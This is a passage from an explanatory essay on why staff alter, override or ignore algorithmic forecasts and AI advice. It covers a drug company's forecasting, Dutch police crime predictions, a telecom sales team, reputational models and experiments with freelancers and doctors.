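In practice, staff put their own judgment into both, since the baselines were the trend lines that logistics managers had refitted and dragged until they "looked right". The managers had reason to care how the lines looked, because they had to present them to colleagues who expected an explanation for every rise and fall. A line that ran close to the last few months of sales was easier to defend to them than one that treated those months as noise, even if the second was the better forecast.

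A logistics manager recalled that logistics had once owned the forecasting process and marketing had owned the forecasts. Senior management then insisted that everyone at the 17 monthly review meetings jointly own and agree the numbers. That was reasonable, because if sales, finance and logistics each work from a different forecast, the company may advertise a product that it has not made enough of. But when management orders joint ownership, everyone at the meeting gets a claim on the number, whether or not they have information that the software lacks.

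Product managers gained the most from this arrangement. At a meeting about animal medicines, the group based its forecasts almost entirely on what one product manager knew about the market, and nobody challenged the forecasts. According to Fildes and Goodwin, the chance to display such knowledge gave product managers prestige. One product manager called the system useful but said that "it needs to be managed", since it could not possibly have the market intelligence.

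That statement was true, and so was the complaint about the software's straight trend lines. But the forecasts covered only two months, and over two months a gradual curve is nearly straight. The flaw was much too small to justify reworking so many baselines, which supports the view that it was a pretext.

### What the changes did to accuracy

The company's records allow a separate check of each step. For the first step, Fildes and Goodwin compared the staff's baselines with forecasts from a similar automatic system. The median error was 14.5% for the staff and 14.8% for the software, so the refitting and dragging had made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers had only two years of sales history to give the software, so its true error may have been somewhat lower.

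The review meetings achieved more, changing 62.3% of the baselines and reducing the median error from 17.3% to 14.3%. (The 17.3% is higher than the 14.5% above, presumably because the two comparisons cover different sets of forecasts.) Yet the changes improved only 51.3% of the forecasts, barely more than half. The median error could still have fallen if the successful changes were larger than the unsuccessful ones.

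The direction of the adjustment mattered here, as it did in the company records described earlier. Increases improved the forecast in 46% of cases and decreases in 59%. The researchers also calculated forecast value added for each product, which averaged −10.7% for increases and +20.1% for decreases. Decreases of less than 10% scored only +3.4%, while those between 10% and 50% scored +25.1% and those between 50% and 100% scored +69.5%.

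These results suggest the meetings brought in some outside information, most of it bad news. A product manager who cuts a forecast by more than half probably knows something definite, such as the loss of a large contract. The baseline work brought in very little outside information. Staff did it largely to get a line that they and their colleagues found believable, and it left the forecasts about as accurate as before. Ownership cannot explain all of this, since the managers also saw causes in random movements and tended to be optimistic.

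### Why the practice lasted

The company had adopted Six Sigma, a method for removing defects from business processes, and one of its Six Sigma projects concerned the forecasts. Managers complained about the "time, effort and resources and pain" that forecasting took, yet nobody on the project questioned how staff used the software. One of the researchers suggested a model that could follow a product's life cycle, which would have fixed the flaw that staff complained about, but the company was unenthusiastic.

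Fildes and Goodwin explain this by what each group would have lost. Logistics managers would have had to learn a new system. Product managers risked having their market knowledge count for less and having fewer chances to steer the forecasts. Senior managers would have faced costs, disruption and probably resistance from their staff. They also believed that their forecasts already came from an advanced system, and they had no figures showing otherwise.

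The software's vendor benefited too. It could sell the same standard product to everyone and leave customers to adapt the forecasts by hand. One of its developers said that a customer who wanted a new feature would have to help pay for it. Because staff changed so many forecasts, they were also less likely to blame the software when one turned out wrong.

Fildes and Goodwin draw on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how people and technologies come to depend on one another. Designers usually try to build the intended use into a product, for example by restricting when users can override it. This vendor built in hardly any restrictions, and the software was popular but the forecasting was inefficient. A stricter product might have made the forecasting more efficient, but fewer of the company's managers would have wanted it.

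Comparing the automatic forecasts with the final ones could have ended the practice, but there was no record of the automatic ones. Staff believed their changes were valuable and did not look for evidence.

### What ended the old system

The American parent company made the change for reasons that had little to do with the British office's accuracy. Its regional offices forecast differently, some with software and some by judgment alone, and managers outside Britain thought this inefficient. In 2011 the parent set up a small central team to check and combine forecasts from around the world. Two years later the parent chose a planning package from the software company SAP for every region, and the British office last used its old system in 2015.

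The parent did not test rival forecasting methods before choosing. Fildes and Goodwin note that the SAP package was known to have limited forecasting ability, but was attractive because it also handled logistics and manufacturing. The British staff's satisfaction with their old system had little influence on the choice.

The new system stopped staff from altering the settings behind the baseline, so they could no longer refit a trend until it looked right. They could still adjust the finished forecast. One manager who led the change estimated that forecasts for established products were now 70% statistics and 30% management judgment, and that judgment made up half of the forecasts for new products. The same manager believed that the average error had fallen by about seven percentage points, but had no data to prove it, and the company had not made a habit of checking.

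The central team wanted local staff to feel that they were not "just receiving a number from the top". Its senior manager described sitting down with the regional offices, showing them the value of the new baseline and working on the final forecast together. A British forecaster who had used the old system heavily was less impressed and missed its flexible graphs.

### The case for ownership

Despite the drug company's experience, the best argument against forbidding all changes is that staff who cannot change an algorithm's output may stop using it. Fildes and Goodwin conjecture that a system that improves forecasts but that people use imperfectly may be better than one that requires perfect use and that people then reject. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues support this.

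Whether a ban would help depends on how many people would abandon the algorithm. Suppose again that the algorithm misses by 20 units and staff miss by 40 when they ignore it, and that they miss by 24 when they may edit its forecasts freely. A ban would reduce the error from 24 to 20 for everyone who goes on using the algorithm, and raise it from 24 to 40 for everyone who gives up on it. The ban makes the average forecast worse if the share of staff who give up is larger than

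(error after editing − algorithm's error) ÷ (error without the algorithm − algorithm's error)

In this example the share is 4/20, or one in five. The less accurate staff are on their own, the fewer of them have to give up on the algorithm before the ban backfires. If editing improves the forecasts on average, as it did in the drug company's review meetings, a ban reduces accuracy even if everyone obeys it. The ban might still be worthwhile, because 80 hours of managers' time a month is a lot to spend on a modest gain.

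This calculation assumes staff are free to ignore the algorithm, as the participants in the experiments were. A company can remove that freedom by feeding the forecast directly into its ordering system. But staff who distrust the forecast can often work around it, for instance by keeping a private spreadsheet and ordering extra stock by another route.

The experiments leave one objection unanswered. Accepting a system is different from accepting its output, as Fildes and Goodwin point out, and the freedom to make changes can increase acceptance of the system while reducing acceptance of its output. The drug company's managers were loyal to their software for well over a decade while replacing most of its forecasts. Users gain little from an algorithm if they discard its results, however much they like it. The defense of ownership is therefore much stronger for small changes than for unlimited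 ones, and a cap on their size is one way to keep them small.

Better explanations might also reduce the need for changes. The Turkish forecast users rated persuasive explanations among the best reasons to leave a forecast unchanged, and an experiment by Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) found that long, confident explanations were the most effective at persuading people to accept a forecast. This is a concern for accuracy, because a supplier can write a long, confident explanation for a bad forecast as easily as for a good one, while a manager who edits a forecast at least has to think about it.

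## Showing that the job still needs a person

Staff who want to show that their job is needed have to make a difference that other people notice, whereas a manager can feel ownership of a forecast after changing it in private. A good algorithm leaves staff few chances to do this. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer checks 500 cases a year. A perfect reviewer would override it ten times. A colleague who approved everything without looking would have almost the same record, and a finance director looking for savings might wonder why the organization pays either of them. Forty extra changes would make the reviewer look much busier to anyone who didn't check whether the changes helped.

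Reviewers may change an algorithm's output because they fear losing their jobs, or because they see a chance to make a dull job important. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes earlier research by Schultze (2000) on system administrators, intelligence analysts and librarians. All three groups were struggling to justify their positions, and this shaped how they interpreted information for their colleagues.

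Companies often pay translators to correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Correcting a mistranslated dosage is necessary, but replacing "begin" with "start" usually isn't, and translators call this kind of unnecessary change a preferential edit. Counting these edits would not show why translators make them. A translator may be following a client's style or may prefer their own phrasing (the ownership motive). Job protection would be a likelier explanation if the same translator made more of these edits when the client could see every change than when the client saw only the finished text. An employer could run the same comparison on staff who edit reports drafted by a language model.

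### Crime predictions in the Dutch police

The fullest account of reviewers gaining importance by changing algorithmic outputs comes from the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch police hired three data scientists to build the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft are most likely. Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021) is based on 31 months of fieldwork in the intelligence department of a police station in a large city, from October 2016 to April 2019, including 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva also published the study as an article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

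CAS divides the country into squares measuring 125 meters on each side. For every square it uses three years of crime records and 47 variables. Nineteen of them describe the population, such as average house prices, and 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. It combines them by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual form, the equation is

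log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Here *p* is the probability of a crime in that square over the next two weeks, each *x* is the value of one variable, and each *b* is a weight the software estimates from past crimes. If *p* is high enough, the square appears in color on a map, with darker colors for higher probabilities.

Intelligence officers had to make sense of this map. They had little to lose, unlike the skilled staff in most accounts of new technology at work. They had previously been "information officers" in a back office, where they looked things up in police databases and passed on the results without comment. One of them described the old department as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. In 2013 they got a new title and a longer job description, which included interpreting data.

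After a 2015 trial of CAS in five cities, evaluators from the police academy proposed that intelligence officers update the predictions for local changes, add further information and explain why each crime was likely. For example, an officer could take into account that the police had just caught a prolific burglar. Such an arrest is outside information in the strict sense, so the police had asked the officers to change the algorithm's output.

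#### Passing everything on

At first the officers hardly changed anything. Police managers didn't look at the map and wanted a weekly overview, so the officers selected every four-hour period of the week from a menu for each of four types of crime, which took 168 selections. Whenever a colored square appeared, they typed the crime, time and neighborhood into a Word document. One officer remembered that doing this thoroughly took a day or two.

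The officers did not know why a square was colored or what the managers needed. They feared leaving out a prediction that later came true, so they reported every prediction and assumed the managers probably understood the reasons. Waardenburg calls them "messengers" at this stage.

They gained almost no influence from it. A full list contained about 28 time periods and 56 locations, and managers found it too long and too vague to act on. The data scientists were also dissatisfied and wanted the officers to add who might commit the crimes and why.

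#### Cutting and explaining

The officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons behind each CAS prediction. One officer, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained why the reasons mattered. If CAS predicted burglaries because there had been many in the past, the police could patrol the area. If CAS predicted them because the residents were wealthy, telling the residents to improve their locks might be better.

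The data scientists answered that the algorithm could not easily display its reasons, and sent a list of the variables. But in a standard logistic regression, each variable adds its own term to the sum behind a prediction, so software can list the terms that contributed most. Another officer said that even a top three would be useful. Such a list would not have identified the causes of crime, because many of the variables rise and fall together, but it could have shown Fred whether past burglaries or population figures mattered more. Waardenburg describes the model as a relatively simple learning algorithm, but also as opaque in practice even to the data scientists. The way the police had organized the work probably hid some of what the officers could not see. The data scientists sat in a different building and met the officers about twice a year.

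With no explanation to use, the officers searched the police databases and found what looked like faults in CAS. People who come home to a burgled house often know only that the burglary happened between, say, 8:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS used the start of that period as the time of the burglary, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. They suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that their own method was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, the lead data scientist insisted that there was a parking area.

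The officers had more success with the police. They went over printed predictions with patrol officers and asked about the houses, locks and street lighting. Managers told them to provide as little as possible, so they cut the list from about 28 time periods to five and from about 56 locations to two. They also added notes such as "outdated locks" and sometimes the names of suspects.

Some of these changes used information that CAS lacked, but others did not. The officers deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before, although the model already included recent burglaries and the time since the last one. They were probably counting the same fact twice, as forecasters can do with holidays.

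In November 2017, Waardenburg and colleagues observed a choice that had even less to do with accuracy. CAS had produced two familiar burglary locations and two that had never appeared before, and an officer was unsure which to recommend. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places and take the predictions less seriously. This was a performative intervention, though its stated purpose was to get patrols to act on CAS, not to make the intelligence department look good.

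The managers came to value the officers' work and gave them about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings. The station won a national award when burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers largely credited the algorithm for the fall. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime, and the managers had been acting on a heavily edited list, so the fall is weak evidence that CAS itself worked.

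#### Replacing the predictions

In the third stage, the officers largely stopped using CAS as their starting point. Their head of department told them that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithms. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool that stored and sorted police reports. It showed patterns in past crimes but made no predictions, and the officers could check every calculation. They decided for themselves what the main problem was and sometimes checked CAS afterwards to see whether its predictions matched their conclusion.

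The officers had gone from altering the algorithm's outputs to overriding them, and the managers did not know. The head of department said that the managers needed only a clear recommendation and that the officers should not involve them in choosing tools. Eventually, the officers presented a single slide with a short recommendation and no source. Managers often looked at their phones during the explanation, then sent patrols to the places recommended on the slide.

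The intelligence officers also influenced the patrols. One of them briefed the commander every morning, and their department became the main source for the weekly list of police tasks, which neighborhood officers had previously drawn up. At one briefing in June 2018, several police officers objected that a suspect on the slide was the wrong sort of person for the predicted crime. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the name came from the intelligence department, so there must be a reasonable link. An intelligence officer had found the name in a database and added it by hand.

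To prevent profiling, the data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS. The lead data scientist and the police managers undid this safeguard by encouraging intelligence officers to add possible suspects. Some patrol officers trusted the result more because they thought it came from a complicated machine.

### Were the officers protecting their jobs?

Waardenburg mainly attributes the substitution to the officers' inability to understand the predictions, but several details suggest they also cared about being needed. One officer, Wendy, remarked that managers could get the information themselves, so the department's "added value" was probably its judgment. She also took pride in the department's new "seat at the table". Officers who think this way have a reason not to tell managers that they mostly agree with the software.

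The officers' secrecy supports the same explanation, but less clearly. If they had only thought CAS was poor, they could have told the managers, who might then have asked for a better system or for evidence that the officers' own choices were more accurate. By saying nothing, the officers avoided both requests. But these managers had asked for short advice and showed no interest in its source, so the officers may have felt they were only giving the managers what they wanted.

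Job protection does not easily explain the early stages. The officers were least sure of their role when they were messengers, so they should have been most eager to add something of their own then, but they copied out every prediction. Then they asked for a tool to display the algorithm's reasons, even though it might have let managers do without them, and they reported faults to the data scientists. They would probably not have done either if they had wanted the algorithm to stay confusing so that they would still be needed.

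There is also no sign that their jobs were at risk. CAS had made their work more important from the beginning, so they had more reason to be ambitious than afraid. The most plausible reading is that they began changing predictions because they could not understand or use them, and that their growing status later made it easier to replace the predictions and less attractive to say they were doing so.

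Crime records alone cannot show whether the officers' choices were better than the algorithm's. If a patrol visits a predicted location and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the burglar away. The police could have found out with a randomized trial like the car-parts retailer's, following the unedited CAS list in some weeks and the officers' list in others, then comparing total crime.

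### Pretending to use the algorithm at a telecommunications company

The sales staff at a large telecommunications company had much more to lose. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2020) studied their department in *Make way for the algorithms*. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary of the two-year field study, about 100 account managers sold to business customers. They took their contacts to lunch and sporting events, and kept track of their families. The company then brought in data scientists, who were unfamiliar with sales, to identify customers' needs from large sets of past data.

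The account managers said they were using the algorithm to find sales opportunities, but they mostly ignored it and carried on as before, without altering its output or openly overriding it. Pachidi and colleagues call this symbolic conformity. Employees often respond this way in the hope that an unwelcome project will quietly go away.

This time the data scientists needed a success, so they hid how little the account managers were using the algorithm and told management that the new approach was working well. The researchers call this symbolic advocacy. Each group's pretense supported the other's. Management fully adopted the technology without real evidence that it worked better than the old methods, and the account managers lost their jobs.

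An invented example shows how this happened. Suppose account managers close 100 sales, 90 of them through personal contacts, but report that the algorithm helped with all 100. Management will credit the algorithm with 100 sales, when it could have contributed to only 10. An account manager who had openly rejected its suggestions and found better customers would at least have left evidence for keeping people in the job.

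The account managers had a motive to protect their jobs, because their expertise and income were both based on personal relationships. But the fact that they later lost those jobs does not show that this motive explains their earlier behavior. Pachidi suggests that employees often play along with a new system because they lack the time to question it or don't want to seem like bad colleagues. The account managers also had a deep-seated disagreement with the data scientists over what kind of information matters, which Pachidi and Huysman (2024) describe in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*. A person who believes that customers buy from someone they trust has a reason to ignore a model based on past data, even if their own job is safe.

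Accounts of the resistance also differ. Waardenburg and colleagues summarize an earlier paper by Pachidi's group, apparently about the same company, in which the account managers refused to engage with the technology at all and the conflict became serious. People can refuse to use a system and still tell their superiors that they are using it. The pretense makes the case unusual, because open refusal would have given management reason to doubt the reported success.

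### Newsrooms and criminal courts

Managers who call their organization "data-driven" may not notice that hardly anyone uses the data. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. She then began collecting material on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that staff in both professions had found similar ways to limit the effect of algorithms on their daily work.

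In the newsrooms, managers had installed programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading each article and for how long, and encouraged writers to follow the figures for their own stories. In some newsrooms, writers did not look at the figures. A few avoided them on principle, and one found them stressful. In the courts, the tools estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date, but many judges and prosecutors did not use them. Some distrusted the tools because private companies had built them for profit, and a former prosecutor objected that the data behind them were controversial.

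So staff in both professions mostly ignored the outputs and had no need to change them. Christin's examples offer little direct evidence that they did this to protect their jobs. A writer who finds traffic figures stressful is trying to work in peace, and a prosecutor who questions the data may be right. The two tools also differ. A traffic count shows how an article has done without recommending anything, whereas a risk score bears directly on a decision the judge is about to make.

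*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compared police and court staff and found that fears of deskilling and of closer surveillance by managers fueled resentment of predictive algorithms. The fear of deskilling is close to the motive of showing that the job still needs a person, because a job that loses the part that takes skill also loses much of the reason to employ a skilled person. Fear of surveillance is different because it makes people want their managers to see less of what they do, whereas people who want to show that they are needed try to get noticed.

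Brayne and Christin identify two forms of resistance, foot-dragging and obscuring data, both of which suit people who want to avoid attention. They also argue that predictive tools move discretion rather than remove it, shifting it to parts of the organization where it is harder to see and harder to hold anyone responsible for it. The one-slide recommendations in the Dutch police station fit this description well.

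It is unclear how far court staff ignore risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which covers four large American criminal courts, notes that interview and observation studies consistently find mixed opinions and uneven use. Yet the bail judges in Albright's study clearly responded to lenient recommendations. Differences between the courts and tools may explain the contrast. Some judges may also be more influenced by the scores than they like to tell interviewers, since admitting that they follow them closely would raise the question of why a judge is needed.

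## A model of overriding to look skilled

A worker who fears looking replaceable may override an algorithm even if the manager judges only by the evidence. Weitzner (2024) shows this with a mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. Nobody in the model dislikes algorithms or miscalculates the odds, yet some workers override an algorithm they know is better than they are.

The worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, such as whether an investment will succeed or fail. Half of all workers are skilled, the rest are unskilled, and each knows which they are. The algorithm is more accurate than an unskilled worker but less so than a skilled one. The worker forms a private opinion, sees the algorithm's forecast and then submits a forecast to the manager.

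The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome, but never the worker's private opinion. The manager uses what they see to estimate the probability that the worker is skilled. The worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible because future pay depends on it.

Without the algorithm, wanting to look skilled would do no harm. Workers could look skilled only by being right, so they would all submit their honest opinion. Once they have the algorithm, the company would like skilled workers to override it whenever they disagree, and unskilled workers to always follow it.

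### Why efficient use cannot last

Suppose workers did exactly what the company wanted, so that only skilled workers overrode the algorithm. The manager would then take any override as proof of skill, even if the forecast turned out wrong. An unskilled worker could therefore gain a perfect reputation just by contradicting the algorithm. Every worker would want to override it, whatever they privately believed, and overrides would no longer prove skill.

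The opposite extreme, in which unskilled workers always submit their own opinion, would not last either. The manager would then learn nothing from an override except whether it was right, so unskilled workers would look better by following the algorithm, because it is right more often than they are.

Weitzner proves that there is only one stable pattern in which the manager can learn something useful from the forecasts. Skilled workers always submit their own opinion. Unskilled workers override the algorithm some of the time when they disagree with it, just often enough that overriding and following are equally good for their reputation. Much the same pattern would arise without random choices if their confidence varied from case to case and they overrode the algorithm when they felt surest.

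### A worked example

The following example uses the formulas from Weitzner's paper but does not appear in it. Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 75% and unskilled workers 60%.

An unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm in 45% of cases. The worker is right and the algorithm wrong in 15% of all cases (0.60 × 0.25), and the algorithm is right and the worker wrong in 30% (0.40 × 0.75). The worker is therefore right in one third of disagreements.

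If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, a manager who saw an unskilled worker follow it in a disagreement would think, on average, that the worker had about a 35% chance of being skilled. Overriding the algorithm would raise that to 100%, which gives unskilled workers a reason to override it, so efficient use would not last.

Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which unskilled workers override. After a correct override, the manager's estimate that the worker is skilled is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6*q*), because skilled workers are right 90% of the time, while unskilled workers are right 60% of the time but act on their opinion only in a share *q* of disagreements. Working out the other three estimates in the same way, an unskilled worker is indifferent between overriding (left) and following (right) when

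⅓ × 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6*q*) + ⅔ × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4*q*) = ⅔ × 0.9/(1.9 − 0.4*q*) + ⅓ × 0.1/(1.1 − 0.6*q*)

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.66, so unskilled workers override in about 66% of disagreements. The manager's estimates are then:

| What the manager sees | Estimated probability that the worker is skilled |
|---|---|
| Worker overrode the algorithm and was right | 69% |
| Worker agreed with the algorithm and was right | 55% |
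| Worker overrode the algorithm and was wrong | 27% |
| Worker agreed with the algorithm and was wrong | 14% |

Being right helps most, but for a given result an override always looks better than agreement.

Unskilled workers would be right 75% of the time if they always followed the algorithm. Instead, their accuracy is 0.34 × 75% + 0.66 × 60%, or about 65%. Across all workers, accuracy is about 77.5%, compared with 82.5% under efficient use and 75% with no algorithm. The company therefore loses about two-thirds of the algorithm's benefit because workers want to look skilled.

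A manager who only counted overrides would miss the problem. Skilled workers disagree with the algorithm in 30% of cases and override it every time they disagree. Unskilled workers disagree more often but sometimes accept its output anyway, so they also override in about 30% of all cases. However, 75% of the skilled workers' overrides are correct, compared with only 33% of the unskilled workers'.

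Weitzner proves that unskilled workers override less as the algorithm improves, because an override is then more likely to turn out wrong. If the algorithm in this example were right 85% of the time, they would override in about 46% of disagreements.

The company can end up worse off than if it used the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers override the algorithm in more than 98% of disagreements, and the average accuracy of all workers is 58.5%. Weitzner suggests that reputation may partly explain why most bail judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, but accepts that simple mistakes may also contribute.

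### Letting an evaluator see who relies on AI

An experimenter can test whether reputation matters by changing what the evaluator sees while keeping the task, the pay and the AI system the same. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) did this with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each answer, an AI system that was right 85% of the time gave its own. If the two differed, the freelancer could keep the first answer or switch.

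The job paid $10, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. For a third of the freelancers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the freelancers that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI help.

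Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched their answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% in the private group, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the freelancers did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's data, that group's gain from the AI fell almost exactly to the visible group's.

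A dislike of AI cannot explain the difference, because both groups used the same system and Almog randomly assigned people to the groups. Fear of automation is also unlikely to explain it, because the number of second jobs was fixed. As in Weitzner's model, the freelancers were trying to look better than other people.

But visibility explains only a small part of the freelancers' reluctance to use the AI. They kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements when their reliance was private and in 44% when it was visible. Some of the private refusals were correct, but the freelancers were right only 55% of the time without help, so many were probably mistakes unrelated to the specialist.

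The experiment also differs from the model in that no freelancer working without the AI was more accurate than it, so there were no skilled workers in Weitzner's sense for the others to imitate. But the AI missed some images that people find easy, so a good freelancer could still stand out by knowing when to overrule it.

Almog also tested what the freelancers feared revealing. They could choose one of three compliments for their public profile, praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the visible group, who were told that the profile would also show whether they had used AI more than average. This is close to Weitzner's idea that workers override to look sure of themselves. But Almog had also reminded the visible group that heavy AI use might worry employers, which may have prompted some of the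 difference.

Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew about their strong work records made no difference. Many said this raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using less AI. In an earlier online experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), people also ignored AI advice and performed worse because of how they might look, even though no money depended on how they looked. The effect therefore does not require a concern for future pay like the one in Weitzner's model.

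### Do evaluators really mark people down?

The freelancers had some reason to worry. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 to score other workers' profiles, paying them more if they ended up with an accurate partner. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points. Accepting three more AI answers therefore lowered a score slightly more than getting one more image wrong.

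Almog's own model shows how much such a penalty could distort decisions. The AI is right 85% of the time, so someone who cares only about accuracy should switch to its answer when they are less than 85% sure of their own, but someone who expects the penalty should switch only when they are less than 49% sure (0.85 − 0.36).

The penalty may reflect a reasonable inference about skill rather than prejudice. If two people both finish with 80% accuracy and one rarely switched, that person was probably better without help. The manager in Weitzner's model reasons similarly. It is less clear that unaided skill should count for so much when the person will have the same AI in their next job.

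Patients also seem to rate doctors lower for using a computer. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) found that people reading short scenarios rated a doctor who made a diagnosis unaided more highly than one who used a computerized aid. HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025) covers a more recent study, in which 1,276 adults rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors.

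Weitzner cites the research by Shaffer and colleagues in support of the model, but one of the results fits the model poorly. The unaided doctor did not score significantly higher than a doctor who had asked an expert colleague. In Weitzner's model, following any advice that the evaluator can also see should make a person look less skilled, whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. A penalty for using a computer but not for asking a colleague suggests that patients object to the computer itself.

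The penalty may fade as AI becomes ordinary. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft software engineers to review the same four pieces of code. They varied whether a note said the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The note had no detectable effect, but the engineers rated code worse when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Some engineers may have missed the note, although reviewers mentioned AI more often when it was there.

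Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use it. Familiarity with AI may have removed a prejudice against engineers who use it. Another possible explanation, based on Weitzner's reasoning, is that reviewers cannot infer skill from AI use if skilled and unskilled engineers all use it.

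People may also hide their use of AI from a human evaluator. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants who expected an AI to assess their work used outside help twice as often as those who expected a human to. The researchers inferred this from whether participants pasted in text. Participants may have expected a human to disapprove of AI help, but some may have taken less care over work that no person would read.

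### Dislike of AI when nobody is judging

Reputation cannot be the whole explanation if people also reject AI advice when they have no evaluator to impress. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish family doctors about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result and then estimated it again. Half were told that the result came from an AI tool, and the others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test.

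Both groups read that the result would correctly identify 80% of patients with an infection and 60% of those without one. A doctor who cared only about accuracy should have reacted to the dipstick and the AI tool in the same way. But the dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI tool changed them by 41% less. About a third of the doctors (34.1%) largely ignored the AI tool, compared with 6.7% for the dipstick.

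The doctors also made less use of the AI's most informative results. On the stated figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. If the probability of infection starts at 50%, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The researchers estimate that a negative dipstick lowered it to about 23%, but a negative AI result only to about 35%. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were also less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result.

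No manager was comparing these doctors or deciding whether to keep them, so they had little reason to ignore the AI just to look skilled. Those who ignored it tended to explain this by citing distrust or a lack of transparency. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish doctors rarely face personal sanctions for mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence that doctors can reject AI advice without any reputational motive, but it does not show that they dislike AI as such. They had used the dipstick test for years, while the AI tool was new and hypothetical. Doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is especially useful for ruling out infection, and they had no such rule for the AI. Huang and colleagues also did not vary whether anyone else could see the doctors' choices, so their results do not conflict with Almog's. A hospital's doctors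 could both distrust the AI and worry about looking dependent on it.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Weitzner assumes that workers know how skilled they are. If they did not, skilled and unskilled workers would respond to a disagreement with the algorithm in the same way, and the manager could learn nothing from an override except whether it was right. Many real workers probably have only a vague idea of their own skill. Most of the Turkish forecast users, for example, got no feedback on the accuracy of the forecasts they changed. A worker who wrongly believes they are skilled will also override too often, but out of overconfidence rather than a wish to look skilled, and the company's records could look much the same in either case.

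The manager must also be able to see the algorithm's forecast. If only the worker sees it, the manager cannot tell an override from agreement, so the worker can look skilled only by being right. Unskilled workers then have no reason to override the algorithm. Weitzner doubts that companies could hide the forecasts from managers for long, because the people who maintain the algorithm need to see them and managers would be tempted to look.

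This assumption did not hold at the Dutch police station. The intelligence officers there may have wanted to look skilled, but they could not do so by contradicting predictions that the managers never looked at.

Weitzner also expects the problem to be small when decisions are frequent, because the manager can soon learn from the results who is skilled. The model suits rare, important decisions, such as a large investment, better than the thousands of sales forecasts a retailer's staff review each week. Yet Almog's freelancers relied less on the AI throughout the 50 images, even though they knew the specialist would see their overall accuracy.

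## Avoiding blame and passing it on

The workers in Weitzner's model fear that a manager will think they are unskilled. Other reviewers are confident in their skill but fear being blamed for one bad outcome, such as an injured patient or a child left in a dangerous home. This fear can lead them to override the algorithm more or less often, depending on which mistake would get them into more trouble.

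Suppose there are only two possible decisions, one of them is right, and the reviewer thinks the algorithm has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let B_o be the blame for an error after overriding and B_f the blame for an error after following. Overriding is a mistake if the algorithm was right, so its expected blame is (1 − *p*) × B_o. Following is a mistake if the algorithm was wrong, so its expected blame is *p* × B_f. A reviewer who cares only about blame will therefore override when

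*p* > B_o ÷ (B_o + B_f)

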